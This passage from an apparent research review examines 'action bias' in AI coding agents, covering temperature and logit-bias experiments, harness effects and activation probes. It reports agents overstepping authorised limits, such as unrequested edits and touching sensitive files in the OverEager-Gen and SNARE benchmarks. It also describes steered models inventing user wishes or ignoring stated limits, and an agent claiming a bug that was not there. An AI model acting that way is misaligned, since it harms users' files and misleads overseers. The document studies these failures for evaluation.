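Other evidence comes from studies of what models prefer or how they describe themselves. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of countries on questions such as which has better vibes or is more democratic. The models made each choice either on its own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The researchers tested whether the models favoured different countries in different tasks.

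They also varied the temperature and the wording for one model, Llama 3.3 70B.

| What changed | Comparisons with a significant difference | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The task | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| The wording, with the same meaning | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| The temperature, from 0 to 1 | 8 of 150 | 5% |

At the usual significance threshold, chance alone would produce a difference in about 5% of comparisons, so the temperature result is what we would expect if temperature had no effect. However, the test could miss a change in how strong the preferences are, because it adds up shifts over all 105 pairs of countries. A lower temperature would make the favourite win more often in every pair, but the favourite is sometimes the first country and sometimes the second, so those shifts would largely cancel. The result is therefore good evidence that temperature did not reorder Llama's preferences, but weaker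 evidence that it left their strength unchanged.

Even so, the contrast with changing the task is striking. The tasks did not assign the model a character, though a video blog and a school essay imply different speakers. All five models shifted towards countries in the Global South when they wrote the video script, and towards the Global North when they answered the question on its own. A bare question is therefore one more setting, so an experimenter who measures action bias with a minimal prompt should not treat the result as the model's underlying rate. Broad preferences were more stable. In a second experiment on 50 outcomes, such as saving lives or receiving money, the rankings from different tasks correlated at 0.96 on average.

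*Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) seems to contradict the temperature result. Six small models rated 60 personality statements about themselves from 1 to 5, at temperatures from 0 to 2. As the temperature rose, neuroticism scores fell (a correlation of −0.59) and extraversion scores rose (0.50). Agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness did not change significantly.

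Some of this may come from averaging increasingly random answers. For example, if a model rates a statement 5 with probability 0.6 and gives each of the other four ratings with probability 0.1, its average is 5 under greedy decoding, 4.0 at T = 1 and about 3.4 at T = 2. The most likely answer is still 5, but the average moves towards the middle of the scale. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou also report that the spread of answers was fairly stable up to a temperature of 0.5 and became unstable above it. They pooled the six models and recorded one answer per statement at each setting, so the study cannot show whether any single model changed.

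The models differed significantly on four of the five traits when the researchers compared their scores over the whole range of temperatures. The exception was neuroticism, which varied most with temperature. This pattern fits stable differences between models better than it fits a general decoding artifact, although self-ratings are poor evidence of how a model will act.

Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, trained models on essays by people with known personality scores, then tested whether the models could reproduce a given profile. They used greedy decoding and report that other temperatures changed accuracy by at most 6%. The best result matched the full profile for only 3 of 32 personality types, compared with one expected from guessing. If the 6% refers to percentage points of that score, it is about as large as the improvement over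 guessing.

Very high temperatures instead test whether an agent can still write valid commands and submit its work. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) ran a coding agent based on Qwen3.5-9B on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. At T = 1, the agent solved 33 to 37% of the tasks under every sampling rule. At T = 2 with plain, top-k or top-p sampling, it wrote three to five malformed commands in its first few turns and never submitted a solution. With a rule that discards unlikely tokens more strictly, still at T = 2, it wrote almost no malformed commands and submitted every time.

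At T = 2, malformed commands would explain both the first group's low edit count, which an experimenter might mistake for restraint, and its unfinished sessions, which might look like an inability to stop. A temperature sweep should therefore record malformed commands, and its conclusions should cover only the temperatures at which the agent can still do the needed work.

### Reading the stopping probability

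*The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) takes the artifact view of stopping, arguing that software selects the end token in the same way as any word and that ending a reply is not a purposeful decision. Its description of the mechanism is correct, but the mechanism is the same if eagerness is a trait or a persona, so an experimenter still has to find out what raises and lowers the probability of stopping.

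The first step is to cut a session where the agent has met the request. For Kimi K3, this would be just after it explained why it had let the failure pass. Running the model once on the text up to that point gives the probability of the end-of-turn token without sampling any sessions.

Reading an action's probability directly is much more precise than counting how often the action occurs. If the true chance is 30%, the rate in 100 sampled sessions has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, while the probability has no sampling error for a given text. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) compared the two methods in a simulated market, where a model chose whether to buy Pampers nappies at a given price. At T = 1, the averages were nearly identical over 1,000 runs, but the sampled choices varied far more than the probabilities.

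A single reading of the probability of stopping can be misleading, because an agent may add a closing sentence before ending its turn. The experimenter should also read the probability at the end of each later sentence, or sample a few hundred continuations from the cut and count how many include an edit before the turn ends.

*ThinkBrake* (2025) provides a useful measure for the readings. The method compares the token that ends a model's private reasoning with the likeliest alternative at each sentence boundary:

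margin = log [p(likeliest other token) / p(end token)]

The software ends the reasoning when the margin is small enough. This method relies on the margin narrowing as useful reasoning runs out. Applying it to action bias would require testing whether the margin for the end-of-turn token also narrows once the agent has done what the user asked.

### Does the probability follow need or length?

The experiment requires pairs of cases that differ only in whether work remains. In one case, the user asks the agent to repair one failing test, and in the other, two. The experimenter cuts off both sessions after the first repair, at the same length and punctuation mark. The table gives invented stopping probabilities for three models.

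| Model | Request met | Work remaining | Difference in log-odds of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 3.3 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.01 | 3.2 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

Models B and C have the same probability of stopping when the request is met, so a user who gave them only finished tasks would see the same eagerness in both. But B's probability depends on whether more is needed almost as strongly as A's does, and B is less likely than A to stop in either case. This pattern is evidence against a pure decoding artifact. C's probability is the same whether or not more is needed.

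That alone would not make C's behaviour an artifact, since C might be unable to tell that work remains. The experimenter should ask a separate copy of C whether the task is finished. If the copy answers correctly, the experimenter should then change features unrelated to the task, such as by adding 500 words of neutral text before the cut or replacing a full stop with a colon. If the probability of stopping changes with these features but not with whether work remains, that would support the artifact explanation.

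Some of the earliest evidence that models can tie stopping to length comes from much smaller networks. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) trained some networks to predict an end token and others without one, then tested both on bracket-matching problems ten times longer than any in training. By the researchers' measure, the networks trained to predict the end token chose the correct closing bracket in 60 to 68% of cases, compared with 86 to 98% for the others. The internal activity of the networks trained with the end token also tracked position in the sequence, which the task did not require.

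These were simple recurrent networks, and their training strings ended only after a long run of brackets, so length was a good clue to the end. Leaving out the end token helped less consistently in a translation task. The study is mainly of historical interest, as an example of how training examples can tie stopping to length when length predicts the end of the text.

Training can also make the end-token probability rise in the right place. More recently, *Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026) adapted a model that writes chest X-ray reports and measured this probability around the point where the real report ended. It peaked clearly there in versions trained on the end token but stayed low in versions without that training. Increasing the weight on the end token reduced overlong reports but could make others too short. We would hope to see a similar peak when a coding agent has met a request,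 though if the reports were similar in length, the model could have found the end partly by counting.

### Adding a constant to the end-of-turn logit

An experimenter can also change the stopping probability directly. Adding a constant b to the end-of-turn logit before sampling at T = 1 has a simple effect:

new log-odds of stopping = old log-odds of stopping + b

With b = 1.8, model B's probabilities in the table rise from 0.20 to 0.60 and from 0.01 to 0.06, which almost reproduces model A. A and B therefore differ almost entirely in how readily they stop. No value of b can do the same for C, because it would raise both of C's log-odds by the same amount.

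For a real agent, the experimenter would increase b in small steps and plot the hit rate and the false action rate at each one. If needless edits fall quickly while needed ones barely change, the agent distinguishes the cases well but stops too rarely. If the two rates fall together, a higher stopping probability makes the agent act less often without improving its judgement.

Under greedy decoding, one run of the model is enough to find the result for every positive constant b in a single reply. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) showed that a positive b leaves the original text unchanged up to the first point where b is at least as large as the margin, and ends it there. In an agent session, this works only until the first early stop, because the user's next message would then arrive sooner.

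Lee applied the method to four versions of an image-captioning model, each trained to mention fewer objects that weren't in the picture. All four also mentioned fewer of the real objects, those that were in the picture. Lee then made the original model stop earlier, so that it named only as many real objects as each trained version did. For three of the four, stopping earlier alone reproduced 58 to 86% of the apparent improvement.

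An experimenter could use the same calculation to compare an eager agent with a restrained one. Suppose their false action rates are 31% and 6%, a gap of 25 points. The experimenter adds a constant to the eager agent's end-of-turn logit until both agents have the same hit rate. If the eager agent's false action rate is then 12%, six points of the gap remain, so earlier stopping accounts for the other 19, or 76%. A high share would show that the agents differ mainly in how readily they stop, but it wouldn't explain why.

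A drop in needless edits means little by itself, because the answers may only have been cut short. *Beyond Truncation* (Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that raises the logits of stop tokens as an answer grows longer and the next token becomes less certain. The software shortened three models' answers by 20 to 35% and met quality margins set in advance. The paper also proves that under greedy decoding the output is always a prefix of the original answer, so the software changed only where the answer stopped.

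The stopping rule ignored the content of the answers. In an audit of 17 answers, the software changed eight of 4,724 decisions, each time to a stop token, and seven of the eight cuts were mid-sentence. The cuts removed 56 sentences with new content and none of the 12 redundant ones. In a separate test, most answers were short enough or certain enough to be left unchanged, which helps explain how the method met its margins.

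This is a good model of stopping that depends only on length and uncertainty, and it suggests a control for agents. The experimenter can compare a session run with the added constant to a copy of the original session cut off at the same length, whatever the agent is doing. If both lose the same number of needed edits and the constant removes no more needless ones than the cutoff does, the agent's stopping probability contains little information about when to stop. Applying the constant only at the ends of sentences would avoid half-written commands.

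A negative constant tests the reverse by making a restrained agent less likely to end its turn. If action bias is simply a failure to stop, the agent should begin making unrequested edits. When Lee made three of the trained captioning models write for longer, they recovered only 2 to 9% of the real objects they had stopped mentioning, and 94 to 96% of the added mentions repeated objects already named. An agent might likewise repeat its explanation without editing any files. That would show that eagerness requires more than a low probability of stopping, since an edit must also be the agent's most likely next action.

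### What commercial interfaces allow

Many of the models in this debate do not let experimenters change the temperature. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, tested how far 205 models could count repeated letters, and found that 33 offered no control over temperature. OpenAI's GPT-5 family and its earlier reasoning models, 27 models together, rejected the setting. Five recent Anthropic models either rejected or ignored it, and one Google model ignored it. If a model silently ignores the setting, changing it would have no effect on the results, which an experimenter could easily mistake for evidence against a decoding artifact.

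Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee greedy behaviour on a company's servers. Dai and Fan measured the length at which ten models lost count, testing each model five times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only one that accepted a temperature of zero, but its results varied the most. Their standard deviation was 7.2% of the model's usual value, compared with 0.7 to 6% for the nine models without temperature control. Experimenters should therefore repeat every case even at zero.

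An interface can hide the model and its instructions as well as the sampling settings. Dai and Fan scanned eight Claude names sold by one reseller and got the same pattern of answers from all of them. The operator later confirmed that all eight names led to a single model running inside a coding-agent harness. Any measurement of action bias through that service would have included the effect of the harness's hidden instructions.

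Repeated sampling still works on closed models because it doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. An experimenter can restart a session from the same point 200 times and count how often the agent ends its turn, asks a question or makes an edit. For an action with a 30% chance, the standard error is about 3.2 percentage points. Comparing matched cases with and without work remaining shows whether the agent stops more often when no work remains, and adding neutral text shows whether length affects stopping. However, a model that hides its reasoning may have chosen the edit before the first visible word.

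Some interfaces also accept a logit bias, a fixed amount that the provider's software adds to the logits of chosen tokens. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) used this to steer models without access to their internal workings. Small changes at every step accumulated over an answer, and the method could shorten output at some loss of accuracy. If the interface lets users adjust the end-of-turn token, the experimenter can vary b and measure the effect, as on an open model. If it doesn't, raising the logits of words that often begin a closing sentence is a rough substitute, but it changes what the agent writes as well as when it stops.

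These experiments cannot rule out a decoding artifact in a model that runs at only one setting. If GPT-5.6 Terra edits less than Kimi K3, some of the gap could come from sampling settings that OpenAI chose and users cannot change. The comparison still shows how the two products behave, but it does not separate the effect of each model from that of its provider's sampling settings.

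## Changing the turn format and the harness

Two products built on the same model can act at very different rates if their harnesses differ, and a turn-format artifact may explain some of the difference.

The harness can influence a model's choice only through the text the model reads. Suppose the harness runs the model again whenever it stops without editing a file, but the text doesn't mention this rule. The rule doesn't change the model's first choice, but it makes an edit more likely by the end of the session, because each rerun gives the model another chance to make one. Experimenters therefore need to record the model's first choice as well as the final result.

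### How layout can produce action

The table lists five features of layout that could make an agent act, with a change to each that leaves the task the same.

| Feature | Change that keeps the task the same | What a turn-format artifact predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a question ends the only turn | The agent can ask the user through a tool and then carry on | More questions and fewer guesses |
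| A list of tools | Reorder the list, or add tools that cannot help | More needless calls in some orders, or with longer lists |
| A loop that restarts the model | Vary the number of restarts, with no new text | The same first choice, but more sessions with an edit |
| Prefilled text | Start the reply with "Let me", with "Okay", or with nothing | The edit rate follows the opening words, whether or not an edit is needed |
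| The agent's own earlier steps | Show the same steps as a colleague's work | The agent continues less often |

Each restart gives the agent another chance to make an unrequested edit, as each turn does in a long session. If an agent makes such an edit in 10% of its replies and the replies are independent, a harness that always collects five replies will record at least one unrequested edit in 41% of runs. A harness that continues until the agent edits something will eventually record one in 100% of runs.

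In a single-turn test, an agent that knows nobody will answer may guess because it can't finish any other way, and guessing could be the right policy. The comparison in the table keeps the user available in both versions and changes only the form a question takes.

### Tools, opening words and templates

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that when every available tool was irrelevant, leading models still called a tool in 19.8% of cases on average, and open-source models did so in up to 37.5%. These are false action rates without matching hit rates, which would show how often the models call a tool when it is relevant. The figures may therefore partly reflect difficulty in judging relevance.

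For OverAct, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of tools. Longer tool lists led to more needless calls, but each added tool had a smaller effect. The researchers suggest that tools added later tend to be less related to the request, so fewer of them seem worth calling. They also shuffled the tools for every request and report that position had a negligible effect. Shuffling does not change what the tools can do, so this is good evidence against one kind of turn-format artifact.

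Many interfaces let developers forbid tool calls, allow them or require at least one. A test that requires a call cannot measure action bias, because it rules out stopping. A fairer test would include a tool that records that no change is needed, so that acting and abstaining are both tool calls.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* varied the instruction instead, from mandatory tool use to no tool use. With no instruction about when to use tools, Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks that models could mostly solve without them. Telling models to use tools only if necessary changed almost nothing. When told to use tools sparingly, they made fewer unnecessary calls but also skipped some they needed.

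The turn format can also make an agent look restrained. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% when it was asked to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting. It described calling tools but never wrote a valid call, so a simple count of tool calls would have shown almost no tool use.

The same paper also tested prefilled text. It used a classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether a question needed a tool, then began the reply with a sentence to match, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool". Tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. The opening sentence clearly steered the rest of the reply, but it had been chosen to suit the question. An experimenter could isolate the effect of prefilling by assigning the sentences at random. If they then changed the call rate equally on easy and hard questions, a careless prefill could produce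 action bias in a model that would otherwise have chosen well.

The best example of the chat template's effect comes from research on how models describe themselves. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) asked eight small open models questions such as what it feels like to be them, and counted disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI". Pre-trained models gave disclaimers in 12% of replies, post-trained models without the chat template in 36%, and post-trained models with it in 53%. Post-training added 24 percentage points and the template another 17.

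Those 17 points may not come from the format alone. The template labels the next words as the Assistant's, so removing it may also remove the Assistant character. Without the template, Gemma 2 9B described a "ceaseless river of data" flowing through it, which sounds more like a poet than an assistant. To change only the format, an experimenter should replace the template's markers with others that still identify the speakers.

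Removing a template can have other side effects. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), six models did better at maths without one. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), models asked for a metaphor about time mostly compared it to a river or a weaver with the template, but gave much more varied answers without it. A change in an agent's edit rate could therefore come from better judgement or from more varied output.

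### Continuing its own work

An agent's earlier steps stay in the text and can influence the next one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inertia to Objectivity*, tested whether models judge search results differently when the models appear to have run the search themselves. The paper calls the tendency to stick with one's own earlier choice "inertia bias".

Their benchmark, IBIS, has 454 cases, each with a question, a search query and the results from Google. In 245 of them the results were irrelevant, so the right step was to search again. In the other 209, at least one page looked worth opening. One version of the conversation showed the model calling the search tool and receiving the results, while the other presented the same results as outside information. GPT-4.1 rejected the irrelevant results 59.2% of the time when they appeared as outside information, but only 20.4% when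 the search seemed to be its own.

One can also calculate d' and c from the published accuracies, counting opening a page as the action and assuming that a model opened a page whenever it failed to search again. The calculation leaves out GPT-4o because that model opened a page in every case that called for it when the search seemed to be its own.

| Model | c, own search | c, outside results | d', own search | d', outside results |
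|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −1.40 | −0.42 | 1.15 | 1.30 |
| Qwen3-max | −1.31 | −1.03 | 1.34 | 1.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.28 | −0.73 | 1.59 | 2.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.78 | −0.07 | 2.40 | 2.42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.60 | −0.25 | 2.13 | 2.30 |

The effect in these figures is mostly a greater readiness to act, though Zhang and colleagues describe it as a loss of objectivity. Every model had a lower c when the search seemed to be its own, while the differences in d' are small enough to be due to chance. This readiness helped when a page was worth opening. GPT-4.1's hit rate was 97.6% when the search seemed to be its own and 85.7% with outside results.

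GPT-4.1 could also judge the results much better than its choices suggested. When the researchers gave it only the task, the query and the results, and asked about relevance, it rejected 86.9% of the irrelevant results and still accepted 96.2% of the useful ones. The question was also narrower, so removing the history may not account for all of the improvement.

When a model was right in only one of the two versions of an irrelevant case, it was the version with the outside results 91.9% of the time. The researchers checked whether some feature of the search results could explain the effect, but eighteen simple features, such as the number of results and the length of the titles, did not predict which cases would change.

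The two versions differ in layout as well as ownership, because only one contains a tool call by the assistant. Qwen3-max had written the queries in advance, so the other models "owned" the searches only because the calls appeared in the assistant's part of the conversation. An experimenter could separate layout from ownership by showing each search as either a tool call or plain text and, in each format, attributing it to either the model or a colleague. If the choice depended on the tool call regardless of who had supposedly run the search, that would be a turn-format artifact. If it depended on the attribution, the persona explanation would fit better, since a character might stand by its own decisions.

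Inertia bias is also narrower than action bias. Both options in IBIS are actions, so the benchmark measures whether a model persists with a course of action, not whether it fails to stop. Zhang and colleagues leave coding agents to future work. A coding version could show an agent a half-finished, unnecessary edit, presented as either its own or a colleague's, and record whether the agent finishes the edit, reverses it or leaves it alone. Inertia bias could also matter for Lim and Neo's audits, where Kimi K3 took over sessions that a Claude model had begun.

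### OverEager-Gen: stated limits and different harnesses

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whole products. Their benchmark, OverEager-Gen, has 500 scenarios in which the request is harmless but the agent has opportunities to go too far. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and the only copy of some production passwords. Fixed rules check the commands the agent ran and the files it changed. The researchers ran about 7,500 tests with four harnesses: Claude Code, OpenHands, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI.

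In one study, Claude Code's overeager rate rose from 0 to 17.1% when researchers removed a statement of what the user had authorised. Claude Code was running Zhipu AI's GLM-4.6 in that comparison, which used 76 hand-picked pairs of scenarios. The rate rose from 3.9 to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 3.9 to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7. The 21.1% figure is unstable, since another random seed gave 6.6%.

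The effect was much smaller in the full set of 500 scenarios, where the wording, files, distractions and traps also varied. GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of scenarios with no stated limits and 11.8% of those with explicit ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Removing the statement of limits also changes what the user has said, so it tests how agents respond to instructions. A test of layout would only move the statement, for instance from the user's message to the system message.

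The harnesses differed more. Sonnet 4.6 went too far in 27.7% of scenarios in Claude Code, 10.4% in Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex CLI and 1.1% in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands' low rates to its practice of asking before it continues, but approval prompts cannot explain the gap because they had switched off interactive confirmation in every harness. OpenHands also completed 74.8% of the tasks, slightly more than any other harness, so it was not simply doing less work.

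Part of the gap between Claude Code and OpenHands comes from a faulty check. Human annotators agreed with only 19 of the 25 overeager verdicts they reviewed. The disagreements centred on one category of scenario, where the check could return an overeager verdict even though there were no files to inspect. In a repeat of the experiment, that category accounted for about 2 of the 10 points between the two harnesses.

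The researchers conclude that the harness matters more than the model because the largest gap between harnesses running the same model, 26.6 points, exceeds the largest gap between models in the same harness, 15.9 points. Both gaps involve the same unusually high result, Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code.

The study also tested only 15 of the 24 possible combinations of model and harness. GPT-5.3 Codex ran only in OpenAI's harness, and two Gemini models ran only in Google's. The other three models ran in all four harnesses, so their twelve published rates allow a fairer calculation. The harness accounts for about 64% of the variance in those rates, the model for 7%, and the interaction for 29%.

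### SNARE: a complete crossing

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same team, tested every combination of the same four harnesses and five models. It ran each pair 500 times and counted 19.51% of the 10,000 runs as overeager. The rates for individual pairs ranged from 4.8% for GPT-5.3 Codex in Gemini CLI to 57.2% for GLM-5 in OpenHands.

The researchers attribute 56% of the variation between pairs to the harness, 21% to the model and 23% to the interaction. They added each of these in turn to a statistical model that predicts the log-odds of an overeager run, and measured how much each one improved the fit. The shares describe differences between the 20 average rates, which by the same measure account for only about 10% of the variation among all 10,000 runs. The rest comes from differences between scenarios and from chance.

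The harness's large share of the variance depends almost entirely on OpenHands. Without OpenHands, the harness accounts for about 9% of the variance in the remaining 15 rates, the model for 50% and the interaction for 41%. The same calculation with all 20 rates gives the harness 57%, close to the published share, so the simpler method doesn't explain the drop.

OpenHands also moved from the lowest rates in the earlier benchmark to the highest in this one.

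| Harness | OverEager-Gen, Sonnet 4.6 | OverEager-Gen, average of three models | SNARE, Sonnet 4.6 | SNARE, average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 17.4% | 19.6% | 14.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 8.5% | 11.2% | 16.1% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.2% | 11.0% | 11.2% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 1.9% | 42.8% | 36.2% |

The most likely reason is a change in scoring. OverEager-Gen checked for particular forbidden actions, while SNARE also counted a run as overeager if the agent added or deleted any file. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that this rule counts changes the user would have accepted. In the runs they plotted over time, the average rate of forbidden actions alone stayed between 1.6% and 6.5%, so the file rule probably produced most of the 19.51%. A harness that leaves behind a temporary script would score badly under this rule, even if the agent did nothing the user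 would mind.

The mix of scenarios also differed between pairs, because SNARE's software directed part of each pair's runs towards the kinds of scenario that had most often provoked overeagerness in that pair. The software also added pressure to the requests, sometimes with a phrase such as "Feel free to clean up anything else", which arguably widens what the user has authorised. The resulting rates measure how often the method can provoke overeagerness, so they don't show how often it occurs in ordinary work.

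In the comparison between harnesses, OpenHands ran at a temperature of zero and the others ran at their default settings, so the 56% may include a decoding effect as well as a harness effect.

A strong harness effect would be compatible with a trait if the models ranked in the same order in every harness. GPT-5.3 Codex had the lowest rate in all four harnesses, which is some evidence of a stable difference, but GLM-5 had the highest rate in OpenHands and the second lowest in Claude Code. In OverEager-Gen, GPT-5.3 Codex had a slightly higher rate than the other three models tested in Codex CLI, so its low rate in SNARE may depend on what counts as overeager.

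### Taking a harness apart

A harness combines at least three things that bear on the explanations differently. The system message may describe a character, so its influence could be a persona effect. The permission rules limit what the agent can do, whatever the model tries. The turn structure, which includes the tool slots, restarts and rules for ending a turn, would be the source of a turn-format artifact. Neither of Qu and colleagues' studies varied these three parts separately.

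An experimenter could separate the effects of the system message, permission rules and turn structure by taking each from one of two very different harnesses, such as Claude Code and OpenHands, and testing all eight combinations. The model, tools, scenarios, sampling settings and time limits should be the same in all eight, and the scoring should count only changes that independent judges consider unauthorised.

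If the overeager rate changes with the turn structure regardless of the system message and permission rules, that supports a turn-format artifact. If the rate changes with the system message, the cause could be the character the message describes or the instructions it contains, and the experimenter would need the controls for persona tests to tell them apart.

When testing permission rules, the experimenter should log every action the model attempts, including blocked ones. If a rule reduces completed actions but not attempts, it has restrained the agent without changing the model's tendency to act. If attempts also fall, the model may be responding to a description of the rule or to an earlier refusal in its context.

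This design needs fairly few runs because each one contributes to all three comparisons. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 15%, each side of a comparison needs about 680 runs, or roughly 170 for each of the eight versions. Three separate experiments would need three times as many runs in total.

The effects may interact, though. A rule that blocks an action might matter little in a harness that then returns control to the user, but a good deal in one that restarts the model after each blocked action, giving it another chance to get around the rule. Detecting such interactions would take more runs.

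The experimenter should also repeat the test with several models, since the same harness change can affect them very differently. In SNARE, moving from Claude Code to OpenHands raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate from 16.8% to 25.2%, but GLM-5's from 8.0% to 57.2%.

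## Reading and changing the model's internal states

If giving the model a hesitant character reduces unneeded edits, the model may have taken on the character, or it may be treating the description as an instruction to hold back. The edit rate can't distinguish these explanations, but measurements of the model's internal states might.

An activation is the list of numbers that a layer of the network computes at a token and passes on to later layers. Probes use activations to predict something, such as whether a tool call is coming. The truth probe that Sturgeon and colleagues used is one example. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction or vector, to the activations while the model runs. A probe can show that the activations contain some information, and steering can test whether changing that information affects the model's behavior. Steering changes the computation that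 produces the logits, whereas adding a constant to the end-of-turn logit changes only how the next token is sampled.

### Predicting a tool call before any text

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The probes used the activations just before the first word of reasoning to predict whether the model would eventually call a tool. Each probe's score was the chance that it ranked a random case with a tool call above a random case without one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best probes scored above 0.9 for both models on two benchmarks.

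The reasoning may still have changed some of the decisions. In one benchmark the list of tools was sometimes empty, so a probe could score well partly by detecting such clues in the prompt. The early predictions also matched those at the end of the reasoning in only a little over 80% of cases.

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that probes could predict tool calls in nearly every model tested, most accurately near the end of the prompt and in the later layers. Activations near the end of the prompt also depend on which tools are available. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), deleting the tool that a request called for shifted the activations towards the tool the model would name instead. Deleting a tool changes what the agent can do, so this shift alone doesn't show a turn-format artifact.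 A direct test for such an artifact would be to reorder the same tools and check whether the same activations change.

Other probes predict whether the model needs a tool, rather than whether it will call one. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* labelled a tool as necessary when the model failed a task without it. By the same measure as above, its probes scored 0.89 to 0.96 on six models. The paper concludes that the models know when they need a tool and fail to act on that knowledge. The result supports only the weaker claim that the need for a tool can be predicted from the model's activations. Activations contain a lot of information about a question, such as how long the numbers in a sum are, and a probe can use information that the model does not use.

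### Steering towards action

Esakkiraja and colleagues also tested whether changing the activations would change the decision. They subtracted the average activation in cases without a tool call from the average in cases with one, which gave a direction v. They then added a multiple of v as the model read the prompt and wrote its reply:

new activation = old activation + α × v

A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool and a negative α pushes it away. The table gives the share of decisions that changed at the strongest setting, and each figure is based on 100 cases.

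| Model and benchmark | Tool call removed | Tool call added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect does not come just from disturbing the model. Steering Qwen worked better when it reasoned first. Without reasoning, the figures for When2Call fell to 18% and 29%, perhaps because a shorter reply gave the added direction fewer tokens to affect.

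One user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark" when the only tool available set the volume. Qwen normally explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100. Two judge models agreed on how to classify 58 of the tool calls that steering added on When2Call. In 53 of them, Qwen invented a fact, a default value or a user's wish in its reasoning, and in the other five it ignored a limit it had acknowledged. The judges knew which response the researchers had steered, which may have influenced them.

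An agent's stated reason for an unneeded edit is therefore weak evidence of what caused it. GLM-5 saw that the reported bug was fixed, then claimed to have found another. That claim may have been a justification of this kind.

These experiments covered single tool calls, so an experimenter would have to build a new direction for editing or stopping. They could build it from sessions that reach the same point and differ only in whether the agent then edits or ends its turn. Tests on new cases should include some that need an edit, to show whether the direction affects the agent's judgement or only its criterion, c.

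### When the choice settles

An experimenter can find out when a model makes a choice by stopping it at successive points in its reasoning, forcing an answer each time, and noting when the preferred answer stops changing. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. The model saw a text map of a nine-by-nine grid with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal. At each step it reasoned and then moved left, right, up or down.

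The researchers define action commitment as the earliest point in the reasoning after which the model's preferred move no longer changes. Over 1,276 decisions, the median commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning. The model changed its preference six times on average before committing. In the 753 decisions where the text also contained a clear conclusion, the preference almost always settled before that conclusion appeared, typically about 520 tokens earlier.

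When the model's preferred move changed, its beliefs rarely did. For 46 of the decisions, the researchers asked the model six questions at each point about the walls around it, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The preferred move changed 682 times, but any of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases (2.1%). In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct.

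The 2.1% figure may understate the role of belief. A model's beliefs about the walls can stay correct while its belief about which route is shorter changes, and none of the six questions covered routes. The measure also misses a change in confidence that leaves the answer the same. Adding the reports did improve predictions of when the model was about to abandon a good move.

Okcu and colleagues also measure a belief-action gap, the value an agent loses by not taking the move that its own beliefs favour:

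gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move

In their worked example, the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47, when moving up has 3.95, so the gap is 1.48. They estimated the agent's beliefs with probes and inferred the values from its choices. The average gap fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 after it. The probes also became worse at locating the agent on the map after reasoning, so better knowledge of the grid doesn't seem to explain the improvement. These figures are rough, because the inferred values predicted only 29% of unseen moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves.

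### Is early commitment impatience?

The grid results are poor evidence of impatience, even though the model committed early. Half of the reasoning typically came after the preference had settled, whereas an impatient agent would presumably have moved at once. A preference can also settle early because the choice is easy. And every step required a move, so the model had no chance to show action bias by moving when it should have stayed put.

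How early a model settles on a choice also depends on the task. Before any reasoning, the grid model gave its eventual move an average probability of only 0.34, while Esakkiraja and colleagues' probes could already predict most tool calls. A prompt often makes clear whether any tool fits, but finding a route takes some reasoning.

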